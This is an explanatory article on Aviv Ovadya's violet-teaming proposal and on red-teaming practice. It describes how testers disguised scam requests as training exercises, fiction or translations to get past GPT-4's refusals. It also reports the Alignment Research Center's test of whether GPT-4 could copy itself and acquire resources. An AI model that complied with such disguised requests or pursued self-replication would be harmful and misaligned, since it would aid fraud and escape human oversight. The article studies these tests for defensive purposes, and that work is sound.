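# Violet teaming: Aviv Ovadya's proposal to use new AI systems to defend public institutions

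## What red teaming tests and what it leaves out

Violet teaming is a proposal to defend public institutions against the harmful effects of new AI systems, partly by using those same systems. Aviv Ovadya, a researcher at Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center who works on the effects of AI on society and democracy, proposed it in March 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4, the language model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, that same month. Ovadya was one of the outside experts OpenAI had engaged to attack the model before its release, which security specialists call red teaming. He proposed violet teaming because he thought red teaming protects too little.

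### Red, blue and purple teams

Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm, so that its makers can fix the faults. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. American military simulations also used red for the enemy during the Cold War, when it stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began to use red teams to assess the security of classified computer systems.

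Blue teaming means defending a system against the attacks and faults that testing or real use reveals. In purple teaming, red and blue teams work together on the security of one system.

Suppose a red teamer is testing a chatbot that can write scam messages. The tester asks for a text message that appears to come from a bank, and the chatbot refuses. The tester then presents the request as a training exercise for bank staff or a scene in a novel, or translates it into another language, and notes which versions succeed. The blue team uses those notes to train the chatbot to refuse the disguised requests. It also watches for and closes accounts that ask for hundreds of near-identical bank notices. In a purple exercise, the two groups work together. The tester tries a disguised request, the defenders check whether it set off their alarm and adjust the alarm, and the tester tries again.

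The firm that runs the chatbot and the customers who use it gain most directly from all this. Official definitions are limited in the same way. *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes a blue team as defending "an enterprise's use of information systems". In the European Central Bank's scheme of simulated cyberattacks on financial firms, the blue team's job is "defending the entity being tested", according to the bank's *Publication of TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Best Practices* (2022). Someone who receives a fake bank message may never have opened the chatbot. She benefits a little from its refusals, since fewer such messages get written. But nothing in the exercise helps her recognise the message that does arrive, or helps her bank warn her, and a swindler whom this chatbot refuses to help can try another. Ovadya made the point in an interview for Marketplace's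 *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says*, saying that in traditional red teaming "you're mostly trying to protect the system itself".

### The GPT-4 red team

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside testers the same month. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document that accompanied the model, more than 50 experts took part. Their fields included chemistry, biological and nuclear risk, cybersecurity, disinformation, fairness, economics, law, education and healthcare. In each round of testing, OpenAI guessed which areas were riskiest, had the experts test them, added safeguards and tested again.

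Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of the testers for her *Financial Times* article *OpenAI’s red team*. The testing lasted six months, but each tester spent only 10 to 40 hours on it, and most of those she interviewed received about $100 an hour. If those hours hold for a group of 50, the outside testing took between 500 and 2,000 hours in total.

The red teamers tested GPT-4 for different risks. Andrew White, a chemical engineer, got it to suggest a new nerve agent. After he connected it to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, it also found a place that could make the agent. Roya Pakzad, who studies technology and human rights, asked it questions about gender, race and religion in English and Farsi. She found overt stereotypes even in later versions, and more invented names and events in Farsi than in English. Lauren Kahn examined how an attacker might use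 the model against military computer systems and got more detailed instructions than she had expected. She and other security testers also saw the answers become much safer over the testing period. The Alignment Research Center, a research group, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help, and found that the early versions it had access to were ineffective at this.

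Some testers tested whether GPT-4 could help with phishing (tricking people by message into handing over information or access), which is very close to the scam example. OpenAI reported that the model was poor at factual tasks such as listing targets, but drafted realistic messages once a tester supplied background on the victim. One expert used it to write targeted emails to a company's employees. In response, OpenAI trained the model to refuse malicious cybersecurity requests and expanded its monitoring of users.

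This is ordinary red and blue teaming, and by its own measure it worked. GPT-4 complied with requests for forbidden content 82% less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. The testing also brought up a harm to society at large. Testers found that GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many domains, especially with a human editor, and OpenAI warned that a profusion of false text could "cast doubt on the whole information environment". OpenAI again responded with refusals, filters, usage rules and account suspensions, which act on the model and on the people who hold accounts. It had no remedy for the wider problem and called for more research, including on "economic and social resilience".

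OpenAI acknowledged that most testers in the exercise had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that its way of finding them had probably favoured the risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi, was the only African tester, according to Murgia. For GPT-4o, a later model, OpenAI used more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages. A wider group finds more kinds of fault, but it still reports them to the developer to fix.

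### Two meanings of "public good"

Ovadya uses the term "public goods" for what such repairs miss. Economists apply it to things that are non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can practically keep others from using them. Street lighting is a common example. Because people can enjoy such goods without paying for them, private firms tend to supply too little.

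Ovadya uses the term more loosely, for something a whole society relies on. In the Marketplace interview he mentioned public institutions and "things like trust and more diffused public goods". Trust fits the economist's definition fairly well, because one customer's justified confidence that a bank's messages are genuine doesn't reduce another's. Reliable information fits only in part, because a newspaper can put it behind a paywall. Courts and election offices are organisations, and too many filings or enquiries can overwhelm them.

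The looser sense is enough to follow his proposal, but the stricter one helps explain why the defences might not get built. A bank that pays for tools to make fraud rarer everywhere cannot charge other banks' customers for the benefit. A developer whose chatbot makes all messages a little less believable suffers little of the harm.

### The sociotechnical criticism

Other researchers make a related complaint from what they call a sociotechnical approach, which considers a technology together with the people, organisations and rules around it. (Alexander Titus and Adam Russell later used the same word in their own version of violet teaming.) Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, made the general case in the journal *Science* in 2023. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra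 Nelson in Science*, Lazar summarised it as an argument against a narrow technical approach and for work that places the risks of AI within the broader systems it is part of. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024) argues that the technical agenda leaves open what accountability society needs from AI companies and how to govern the technology.

*Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) records Lazar's opening remarks at a Stanford meeting in November 2023. As a remedy, he wanted to combine deep technical work with an equally robust understanding of incentives and power. His argument concerns AI safety as a whole and does not rest on any study of red teams.

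Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), found little agreement on what AI red teaming is. They surveyed the research literature and compared six exercises, including OpenAI's test of GPT-4, Microsoft's test of Bing Chat and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. The exercises differed in their purpose, in the people and time available, and in what the organisers did with the results. Specific examples of the harmful behaviour found were published for only three of the six. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which his successor revoked, mentioned red teaming eight times but also left unclear which risks testers should look for and how developers should handle what they find. Feffer and colleagues concluded that offering red teaming as the answer to every safety concern "verges on security theater". They relied on what companies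 had disclosed, so they may have missed better work that was never made public.

As a remedy, they propose a set of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise: which version of the model is under test, what level of risk is acceptable, who will see the report, and who will carry out the fixes. This would make exercises easier to compare, but it would help a bank or an election office prepare only if the organisers chose to share what they had learned.

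Even a well-specified test can cover too little. Majumdar and colleagues argue, on conceptual grounds, that AI red teaming has narrowed from an exercise in critical thinking to a search for flaws in models. They propose adding "macro-level" red teaming of the whole system to "micro-level" red teaming of the model. The macro level would cover seven stages, from the first idea to retirement. At the first stage, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all and whom the project might affect.

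Some field evidence supports their diagnosis. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, drew on 26 interviews and on observation at three public red-teaming events. It found that red teaming mostly meant typing prompts into a finished model, or having software do so. Participants from the public could judge an existing system but had no part in shaping one still in development. Singh and colleagues want the public involved as a stakeholder much earlier, and they want testers to examine the organisation that builds a model and the society that receives it. The two works are not fully independent, since Majumdar and Pendleton belong to the same Alliance.

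A more recent paper, *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), draws on past failures of sociotechnical systems and emphasises the role of the organisation. It recommends that organisations give safety staff senior posts, reward habitual critics, and examine themselves honestly after near misses. It argues that these measures can improve safety but will never make it a solved problem.

Red teaming also raises the question of who decides what counts as harm. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) compare it with the early years of content moderation on social media, when platforms left such decisions to their own engineers and often underestimated the abuse that women and minorities faced. They add that employees may be unable to refuse a red-teaming assignment, that companies increasingly pass the work to outside contractors, and that spending hours drawing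 out vile material can do psychological damage. They propose that computer scientists and social scientists study red teaming together. The paper is an essay by four Microsoft researchers and reports no new data. It says that companies reward outside experts with prestige or free access "rather than dollars", but most of the GPT-4 testers whom Murgia interviewed were paid.

Nearly all of these remedies would change how developers test, by starting earlier, involving other kinds of people or examining more of the organisation. They offer much less guidance on what a bank, a newspaper or a court should do once the system is in use. Majumdar and colleagues briefly mention violet teaming as a more effective approach that is now emerging. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025), which Ovadya co-wrote, comes closer to filling that gap by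 proposing research on the benefits as well as the risks that arise when people and AI systems interact.

### The case for narrow tests

Defenders of model-level testing can reasonably reply that action at the training and release stages can reduce the risks of later uses, an argument that appears in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*. A refusal trained into the model carries over to the products that other firms build on it. OpenAI acknowledged that this is also a drawback. A threat to kill is out of place in a chatbot for children but acceptable in a story, and a change to the model affects both.

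Narrow tests also tend to give clearer results when the tester knows which flaw to look for. Developers often choose a broad brief, such as finding any "harmful" behaviour, in the hope of varied findings, but Feffer and colleagues found that a broad brief does not always produce them. In one exercise, some testers with limited time kept returning to the same risk area because harmful answers were easy to get there, and they neglected other areas. In the phishing test of GPT-4, by contrast, a definite question led to a definite answer and a fix. These cases only suggest that narrow tests give clearer results, since nobody in them gave matched groups of testers a broad and a narrow brief and compared what they found.

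However, a narrow test can look only for flaws that someone has already identified. Paul Röttger, who tested GPT-4 for harmful content, told Smith (2023), in *'The risk surface is massive'*, that it is "very difficult to predict how these models will be used". Heather Frase, who tested the model's capacity to aid crime, told Murgia that systems behave differently once they are in real use, and she wanted a public ledger of incidents, like those for consumer fraud. For the scam chatbot, a developer can count how many disguised requests the model refuses. But no set of prompts to one model will measure whether people have stopped believing genuine messages from their banks, because that depends on messages from many sources over months or years.

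## Ovadya's definition and the argument for it

Ovadya proposed sharing what testers learn about a system with the people outside the company who have to cope with its effects. In a *Wired* essay, he defined violet teaming as working out how a system such as GPT-4 "might harm an institution or public good" and supporting people who use "that same system" to build defences for that institution or good. Titus (2023) quoted the definition in *Violet teaming and Strategic Cooperation on AI-Driven Innovation*, a set of slides for a meeting at the US National Academies.

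The definition contains four conditions:

- someone identifies a harm that the system could do to an institution or public good;
- someone builds a tool to defend it;
- the tool uses the same system;
- the developer supports the work.

The definition doesn't specify who provides the support in the last condition. It is probably the AI system's developer, because in the Marketplace interview Ovadya spoke of giving people building such tools access to the technology, and only the developer can do that before release.

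In a Twitter thread of 16 March 2023, Ovadya called for the work to begin before a model's release, through an early-access incubator where selected groups would use the unreleased model to build defences. He told Marketplace that this should happen "as much as possible" before release, so defences built later can still count as violet teaming.

Suppose that, months before the scam-writing chatbot is released, testers find it can imitate any bank in dozens of languages. The developer lends the model to a group of banks, which use it to build a service for checking suspicious messages. Customers forward a message, and the service compares its wording and links with those in the bank's real messages. The service is already running when the chatbot goes on sale, and it can also catch messages that scammers write with other companies' chatbots.

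One online commenter called the name "a careless analogy" because red teaming and strengthening institutions need different skills. The criticism is fair for most of the work, since someone who is good at tricking a chatbot into forbidden answers has no special knowledge of how a bank talks to its customers. A developer who took the name literally and left the whole job to its red team would be giving much of it to the wrong people. But finding the harm is closer to red teaming, and the GPT-4 testers noticed a threat to public information as well as faults in the model.

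### Harms that refusals cannot prevent

Ovadya's argument in the thread is roughly that powerful AI affects schools, courts, markets and shared knowledge, and that fixes inside the model cannot protect them. He says developers cannot repair most of the damage themselves, but AI can reduce some of it, and developers are the first to see how. He concludes that they should help others build the defences.

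In March 2023 the claim about institutions was mostly a forecast. Ovadya told Marketplace that the impact was "enormous" but gave no measurements. He did describe one way it could happen, in which an institution receives more input than it can handle. Open-source software, whose code anyone may use and which volunteers often maintain, has since provided an example. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), maintainers have faced a flood of poor bug reports written by AI. These reports take almost no effort to produce, but a maintainer has to read each one before dismissing it. A court that received thousands of machine-written filings would have the same problem.

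Refusals do little to prevent this kind of harm. Asking a chatbot to describe a suspected bug or help with a court form is legitimate. The damage comes from the number of requests, and a developer could prevent it only by refusing honest users too.

For other harms the premise is too strong. A chatbot that refuses to write a fake bank notice prevents that notice, at least until the swindler tries elsewhere. Ovadya didn't reject such measures, and he called for "more blue teaming" in his thread. His argument depends only on the weaker claim that fixes inside the model fail to prevent a good deal of harm.

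### Who repairs the damage and who pays

A developer cannot decide how a bank contacts its customers or which filings a court accepts, so even when it knows exactly what should change, it has to persuade the institutions to change it. Holding the model back until they are ready would mean slowing down. Ovadya told Marketplace that many people were calling for a slowdown but "the economic incentives aren't there", so society should make itself resilient as fast as it can.

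But the same incentives also discourage violet teaming. The banks' checking service would protect many people who never pay the developer anything, and a developer that waited for the banks to finish it could fall behind a rival that didn't. So Ovadya's argument works only if violet teaming burdens a developer much less than delay does. That is plausible where violet teaming can happen while the developer prepares for release. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and an incubator could have used part of that time without delaying the release.

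AI developers have better incentives to help defenders in cybersecurity than in most fields. Large companies pay for security, and AI developers depend on the same open-source software as everyone else, as Anthropic has acknowledged about its own infrastructure. OpenAI has committed $1bn in subsidised access to its cybersecurity programme for defenders with few resources (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). The subsidy probably costs OpenAI less than $1bn, since OpenAI sets the price of the access. Developers have much less to gain from helping a school or a small court.

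### Why defenders should use the same system

The commenter who disliked the name also asked why the defence should use the same technology, and preferred a "resilience incubator" whose members could choose any tools. In his thread, Ovadya claims only that the technology can reduce "some" harms, which is compatible with this. His definition is stricter, because it excludes defences built without the system. Yet a bank might protect its customers better by never putting links in its messages, and a court might do best to hire more clerks.

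There are still two good reasons to use the same system. A machine can produce more text in an hour than any office can read in a week, so some of the reading may have to be automated. The developer can also provide access to the model, which others cannot. Neither reason shows that the model is the best defence in a particular case, and an incubator that insisted on using it could pay for the wrong tool.

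A further objection is that the tools also help attackers. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes an automated process that finds Linux flaws that let a user with limited rights take over a machine, works out how to exploit them, and writes patches. One run in 2026 produced patches for 948 flaws for $1.2 million, or roughly $1,270 each. An attacker with the same process could skip the patches and might need only one of the flaws. The Hacker News (2026) reported that attackers were already using AI to shorten the time between finding a weakness and exploiting it. Defenders therefore benefit from such a tool only if they get it earlier or act on its results faster than attackers. This is the best argument for Ovadya's preference for starting before release.

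Defenders who build on a developer's model also depend on that developer and its government. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic disabled two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Mythos 5 was the version Anthropic had reserved for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The US government had ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* that Anthropic suspended everyone because it couldn't check nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls about three weeks later, after first letting a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. A foreign bank whose fraud checks ran on Mythos 5 would have had to wait or switch to another model. Defenders can reduce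 this risk by designing tools that work with several companies' models, though such tools are less closely tied to the "same system".

The last premise, that developers see the openings first, is true of what a model can do but less true of what an institution needs. A developer may discover that its model drafts excellent legal complaints but not know which courts are already short of staff, so the incubator would need people from the courts as well as programmers. The developer's lead in knowledge also shrinks quickly once the model is on sale.

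### The PHP flaws

PHP is a free programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. It fits economists' idea of a public good better than most of Ovadya's examples do. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency patches for two flaws, each rated 9.2 out of 10 for severity. Either flaw could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

Constantin reported that the security firm Calif had found one of the flaws in August with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model. OpenAI had funded the audit through Patch the Planet, a programme for securing open-source software. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, found both flaws independently some weeks later, using its own software, GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of coordination in which PHP's maintainers led the repairs while OpenAI, Wiz, the internet company Cloudflare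 and others prepared protections.

News of the flaws spread before the patches were ready. The cybersecurity agencies of the EU and Britain advised organisations to take systems offline, and many websites shut down. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that a request resembling an attack reached the security firm's decoy servers about 16 hours before the release. The decoys could record attempts but could not be broken into, so they don't show whether real servers were compromised. Attackers later exploited the flaws, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no sign of a mass campaign. In December, Irei was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the industry had overreacted.

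The case clearly meets the condition of developer support, since OpenAI paid for the audit and helped to organise the response. It largely meets the same-system condition too, because an attacker could have searched PHP with the same model that Calif used. The case fits the other two conditions less well. OpenAI was worried that criminals would use AI to find serious flaws, which is a harm to shared infrastructure, but the worry was general and the audit did not start from a specific threat to PHP. The patch that now protects websites contains no AI, and counting the audit itself as the defensive tool stretches the definition.

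The work also came after release, since Calif said it had used only generally available models. It said it had used no special tools, and that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model. OpenAI uses the term "Defender's Window" for the time in which defenders can find such flaws before criminals do. Here the window existed because Calif looked first, and Wiz's independent discovery suggests that it lasted only weeks.

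Finding the flaw may not have been the main obstacle. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reported that PHP's small team of maintainers had known of one bug long before it became public. A better model would not have helped much with that, though more maintainers might have. OpenAI's programme tries to reduce maintainers' workload. The company says its security engineers check findings before passing them on and help write patches and tests. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, reported that after the PHP emergency OpenAI also published a five-stage plan for disclosing AI-found flaws, which lets maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

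### Restricted access to Claude Mythos

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, is closer to Ovadya's incubator. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic didn't release it to the public because it thought no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Instead, it gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair that software before other developers had equally capable models.

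By 22 May the partners and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model. These are the partners' own counts, as Anthropic reported them, but outsiders checked some of the results for open-source software. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model estimated that 6,202 of the flaws it found there were high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, examined 1,752 of these. They confirmed that 1,587 were real flaws and that 1,094 were high or critical, so most of the flaws they examined were real, but the model had often overrated their severity.

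Repairs went much more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to open-source maintainers, and only 75 had been patched by that date. Some of the delay was normal, since many of the reports were recent and Anthropic's disclosure policy allows 90 days. But Anthropic also admitted that its programme, which was meant to protect open-source software, was adding to the load on already overloaded maintainers, some of whom asked it to slow down. Companies using a less capable model that was already on general sale patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, which Anthropic attributed largely to their being able to fix their own code. This is good evidence for Ovadya's premise that AI developers cannot do most of the repairs themselves. It also suggests that early access is most useful to institutions with enough staff to act on what they learn.

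Glasswing meets all four conditions if widely used software counts as a public good. Anthropic named the harm in advance, supplied the model and supported the work. Anthropic and its partners also built reusable tools around the model, including one that maps a program's code to find its most likely targets. In one case, which involved the kind of fraud in the chatbot example, Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. Anthropic didn't say how many frauds the model missed or how often it raised false alarms, so the case shows only that such a use is possible. Glasswing's resemblance to the incubator isn't evidence that Ovadya's proposal influenced Anthropic.

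In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). By November the arrangement had changed. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two versions of one underlying model on the same day. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, which lets them do work that Fable's safeguards would block.

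Approved defenders thus now get fewer restrictions, for as long as Anthropic approves them, instead of getting the model months before the public. This still gives them an advantage over an attacker who has only Fable, but not over one who has a comparable model from elsewhere. They pay at least $8 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

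Security teams that use Mythos 5.2 to protect shared software can meet all four conditions, though without the head start that Ovadya wanted. Access for biomedical research is harder to classify. A laboratory that uses the model to design a cancer drug isn't defending against a harm from the model, but one that used it to detect engineered viruses would be much closer to what Ovadya had in mind.

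## Tools for shared knowledge, trust and public decisions

The defences Ovadya described in his March 2023 thread concern what people read and believe more than software flaws. His two examples were detectors of AI-generated content, which he conceded have limits, and contextualization engines, which help people understand online content by supplying its context. He also wanted governance that could keep pace with the technology.

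### Detecting machine-written text

One of the two kinds of detector is a classifier, which is trained on many samples of human and machine text to learn the statistical patterns that distinguish them. OpenAI released one in January 2023. In OpenAI's own tests, it recognised only 26% of machine-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. OpenAI withdrew it that July. If one message in ten were machine-written, a classifier with those error rates would flag about 107 of every thousand messages, including 81 written by people.

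The other way is watermarking, which needs the developer's help. In one common scheme, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves each time the model picks a word, and the model picks more often from one half. Anyone with the key can then count the words from the favoured half. Suppose they make up 70% of a marked text, against about 50% of ordinary writing. A marked text of 200 words would then contain 140 of them instead of about 100, which almost never happens by chance. A marked 20-word text message would contain 14 instead of 10, but about one in 17 unmarked messages also contains 14 or more. So a watermark that works well on an essay may be useless on a short fake bank notice. Rewording a text also weakens the watermark, and a swindler can avoid it altogether by running a downloadable model that doesn't add one.

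The weakness with short texts matters because text may be a larger problem than visuals. Sebastián Valenzuela and Aliaksandr Herasimenka, of the International Panel on the Information Environment, argue that text is the biggest misinformation threat from generative AI, according to a summary in Tech Policy Press (2026).

Even a perfect detector would show a bank's customer only whether a person or an AI wrote the message, not whether it was fraudulent. The bank may well use a chatbot to draft its genuine notices, and a swindler can still write without one. In his interview with Marketplace, Ovadya described a more useful tool, which would analyze incoming text to detect whether someone is using it for fraud or manipulation. Such a tool has to take into account the message's request and its source, which is already close to supplying context.

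### Contextualization engines

Suppose a photograph of a flooded street spreads online with a caption claiming it shows yesterday's storm. A detector would correctly report that the photograph is real, while a contextualization engine would look for where it had appeared before and what it showed.

*COVE* (2025) describes a method for doing this with images. Ovadya had no part in it, but it shows the steps such an engine might take. The method first gathers three kinds of evidence at once: captions that accompany the image elsewhere on the web, related Wikipedia entries, and descriptions that software generates from the picture. A language model then uses this evidence to answer questions about the image's context, and Wikipedia passages fill some of the gaps. Sometimes the evidence gathered at the start is enough to judge the caption. Otherwise the method judges it last, using the context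 it has worked out. A reader of the flood post would learn that the picture came from, say, a six-year-old news report, and could check that for herself.

*Effective Yet Ephemeral Propaganda Defense* (2025) used a simpler tool for written claims. A language model receives a potentially misleading statement, can search Google up to three times, and writes an explanation for the user. One sample answer says that electric cars generally do less environmental harm over their lifetime than petrol cars, although making them does a lot of environmental harm. The protection worked but did not last, and the paper argues that people need it more than once.

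Timing is another difficulty. According to Valenzuela and Herasimenka, context works best when people get it before they see the false content, but readers who must consult an engine themselves will usually do so afterwards. Platforms can attach context automatically, but they miss a lot. Meta, Facebook's owner, had promised to label climate misinformation, according to Platformer's *Facebook's big new experiment in governance*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, then found labels on only about half of the posts promoting articles from the leading publishers of climate denial.

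AI could help fact-checkers cover more material, and the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) builds AI tools so that small teams can work "at internet scale". Contextualization engines fit violet teaming well because a model that can write a thousand misleading posts can also look up the background to that many, and its developer could give fact-checkers access to it before release.

### Bridging-based ranking

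A contextualization engine has to rank the context it finds, and people on opposite sides of a dispute may both distrust the order. Ten months before he proposed violet teaming, Ovadya suggested a principle for such choices in *Bridging-Based Ranking* (2022). He wrote mainly about social media but noted in a footnote that the principle also applies to contextualization engines.

Most large platforms rank posts by engagement, putting first the posts they predict will get the most clicks, comments or viewing time. Ovadya objects that attention can be converted into money and power, so a ranking system determines which behaviour is rewarded. Divisive posts hold people's attention, the system shows them to more people, and politicians and journalists learn to produce more of them. A bridging system instead rewards what people on different sides of a divide both value.

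Suppose two groups of equal size rate two posts. Post A has 90% approval in the first group and 10% in the second. Post B has 45% approval in each. Ranking by average approval puts A first, 50% to 45%. Ranking by the lower of the two groups' approval rates puts B first, 45% to 10%. This second rule is a simple form of bridging. Under it, post A's author gains nothing by raising approval in the first group while approval in the second stays at 10%.

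Polis, an open-source tool that Taiwan has used for public consultations, infers groups from people's votes. Participants vote on short statements written by other participants, and the software records agreement as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. It places people who voted alike close together on a two-dimensional map, divides the map into two to five clusters, and highlights statements with support across all of them.

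This account of Polis comes from *Bridging Systems*, a paper that Ovadya wrote with Luke Thorburn. They define the goal as greater mutual understanding and trust across divides, and treat approval from both sides as only a sign of it. They also distinguish bridging from showing people more posts by their opponents, which can make relations worse. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) observed that researchers still lacked a fully rigorous definition of bridging, so two systems described as bridging may reward different things.

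The lower-approval rule may rank a picture of a puppy above every post about immigration, and it will rank a true statement low if one side resents it. Ovadya concedes that platforms may also need to promote information the public needs over material that is "bridge-building but frivolous". He takes seriously the criticism that heavy-handed bridging could stifle activism, and wants research on how to tell constructive conflict from destructive conflict. The diagnosis is also in doubt. *Bridging Systems* reports that hostility between political camps has grown in many countries along with digital communication, but that researchers dispute how much one causes the other.

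Ovadya considers two popular alternatives and finds both too weak. Showing the newest posts first rewards whoever posts most. Letting users choose their own ranking systems gives them more control but does little to change what politicians and journalists gain by being divisive. This second argument is persuasive only if most users would keep choosing something like engagement-based ranking, which he assumes but doesn't show.

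Ovadya suggests that bridging could appeal to companies because it might improve their brand, ease pressure from regulators and cut moderation costs. Meta was paying a single moderation contractor more than $500 million a year. But he admits that managers whose pay depends on short-term figures may not take the risk.

### Community Notes

The best-known bridging system is Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter), originally called Birdwatch. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate how helpful the notes are. X shows a note publicly only if people with different viewpoints rate it as helpful.

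The system works out viewpoints from the ratings themselves. In its basic form, it models each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software chooses the values that best fit all the ratings. If only one side likes a note, the last term accounts for most of the praise and the note's helpfulness score stays low. The score rises when both sides like the note, because viewpoint cannot account for that praise. X publishes the note when the score passes a threshold.

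The early evidence that Ovadya cites is encouraging but thin. In Twitter's own surveys, most American respondents across the political spectrum found the published notes somewhat or extremely helpful. He also cites a 2021 study by Allen, Martel and Rand, which found that the combined ratings of enough users came fairly close to those of professional fact-checkers. He counts as further support the study's finding that a note appeared more helpful when a larger share of its ratings came from the writer's own political side, but this weakens the case for relying on the ratings. It is a reason to correct for viewpoint, but it doesn't show that the correction works. Surveys of whether people like the notes also don't establish that they trust each other more.

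The rule that protects Community Notes from one-sided notes also makes it fail in predictable cases. When people disagree about the facts, an accurate note may never get enough approval from the side it embarrasses. Notes also need ratings before the public can see them, so a false post can spread widely in the meantime. Meta now uses community notes too. Tech Policy Press' *The Web Needs a Context Layer Built on a Shared Protocol* calls them promising but criticizes the systems for being proprietary, because each company controls the context on its own platform.

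### Whether bridging counts as violet teaming

Bridging and violet teaming both aim to protect trust, but Ovadya does not seem to have described bridging as a form of violet teaming. The Marketplace interview covers violet teaming and democratic decisions but doesn't mention bridging. DemocracyNext's biography, *Aviv Ovadya*, lists his work on detection limits, red teaming and bridging together as ways to make the information ecosystem robust against new technologies. The most specific link is the footnote on contextualization engines, which he wrote before he had the term "violet teaming".

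Community Notes is not violet teaming by Ovadya's definition, because it responds to misleading posts in general and nobody built it with a system whose harm they had first identified. A redesigned social media feed comes closer, since the platform's ranking software causes the damage and much the same software, with the same data on who reacts to what, could reward bridging instead. But changing the feed repairs the platform's own product, which is more like blue teaming.

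A clearer case of both bridging and violet teaming would start with testers finding that an unreleased language model can flood a city's public consultation with thousands of plausible comments. The developer would then give the city early access, and the city would use the model to group the comments by argument and pick out proposals that residents on both sides of the issue support.

### Citizens' assemblies

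Someone still has to decide what a ranking system should reward, or what a new model should be allowed to do. Ovadya trusts neither companies nor politicians with these decisions, since both gain from controlling attention. He told Marketplace that he was looking for broad democratic decision-making "at the speed of technological change".

His main answer is the citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people, chosen by lottery to resemble the whole population, who study a question and vote on what to do. Ireland has used one on abortion, France on climate policy and South Korea on nuclear power. In the Belfer Center's *Towards Platform Democracy*, a working paper from 2021, Ovadya explains how Facebook could use one to set its rules on political advertising in the United States:

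1. Facebook pays a neutral organisation a fixed sum to run the assembly.
2. Facebook promises in advance to adopt any recommendation that wins, say, 70% of the vote, or to explain in detail why it rejects any that wins 50%.
3. The organisers choose about 100 people by lottery and pay them for their time.
4. The members spend one to three weekends learning from experts, politicians, campaigners and the company.
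5. They debate in small groups with trained facilitators, draft proposals and vote.

Ovadya thinks the whole process could take less than three months. It would have fitted into the roughly seven months between the end of GPT-4's training and its release.

Meta tried something similar on his advice. Between February and April 2022, it ran three online assemblies with the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a consultancy. Meta's *Our Community Forum on Climate Misinformation* reports 257 participants from Brazil, France, India, Nigeria and the United States. Participants considered what Facebook should do about climate posts that mislead without making a claim that fact-checkers can disprove. After briefings and discussion, they voted on four options: inform users, reduce the posts' spread, ban them, or do nothing.

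All three assemblies preferred informing users, for example with warnings or links to authoritative facts. According to BIT, participants generally opposed reducing the posts' spread because they thought it would stifle discussion. An earlier BIT account is hard to reconcile with this, since it said they wanted action "to curb the spread" of such content. The preference for informing users fits contextualization engines better than bridging-based ranking, which moves some posts down to move others up, although nobody asked participants about bridging.

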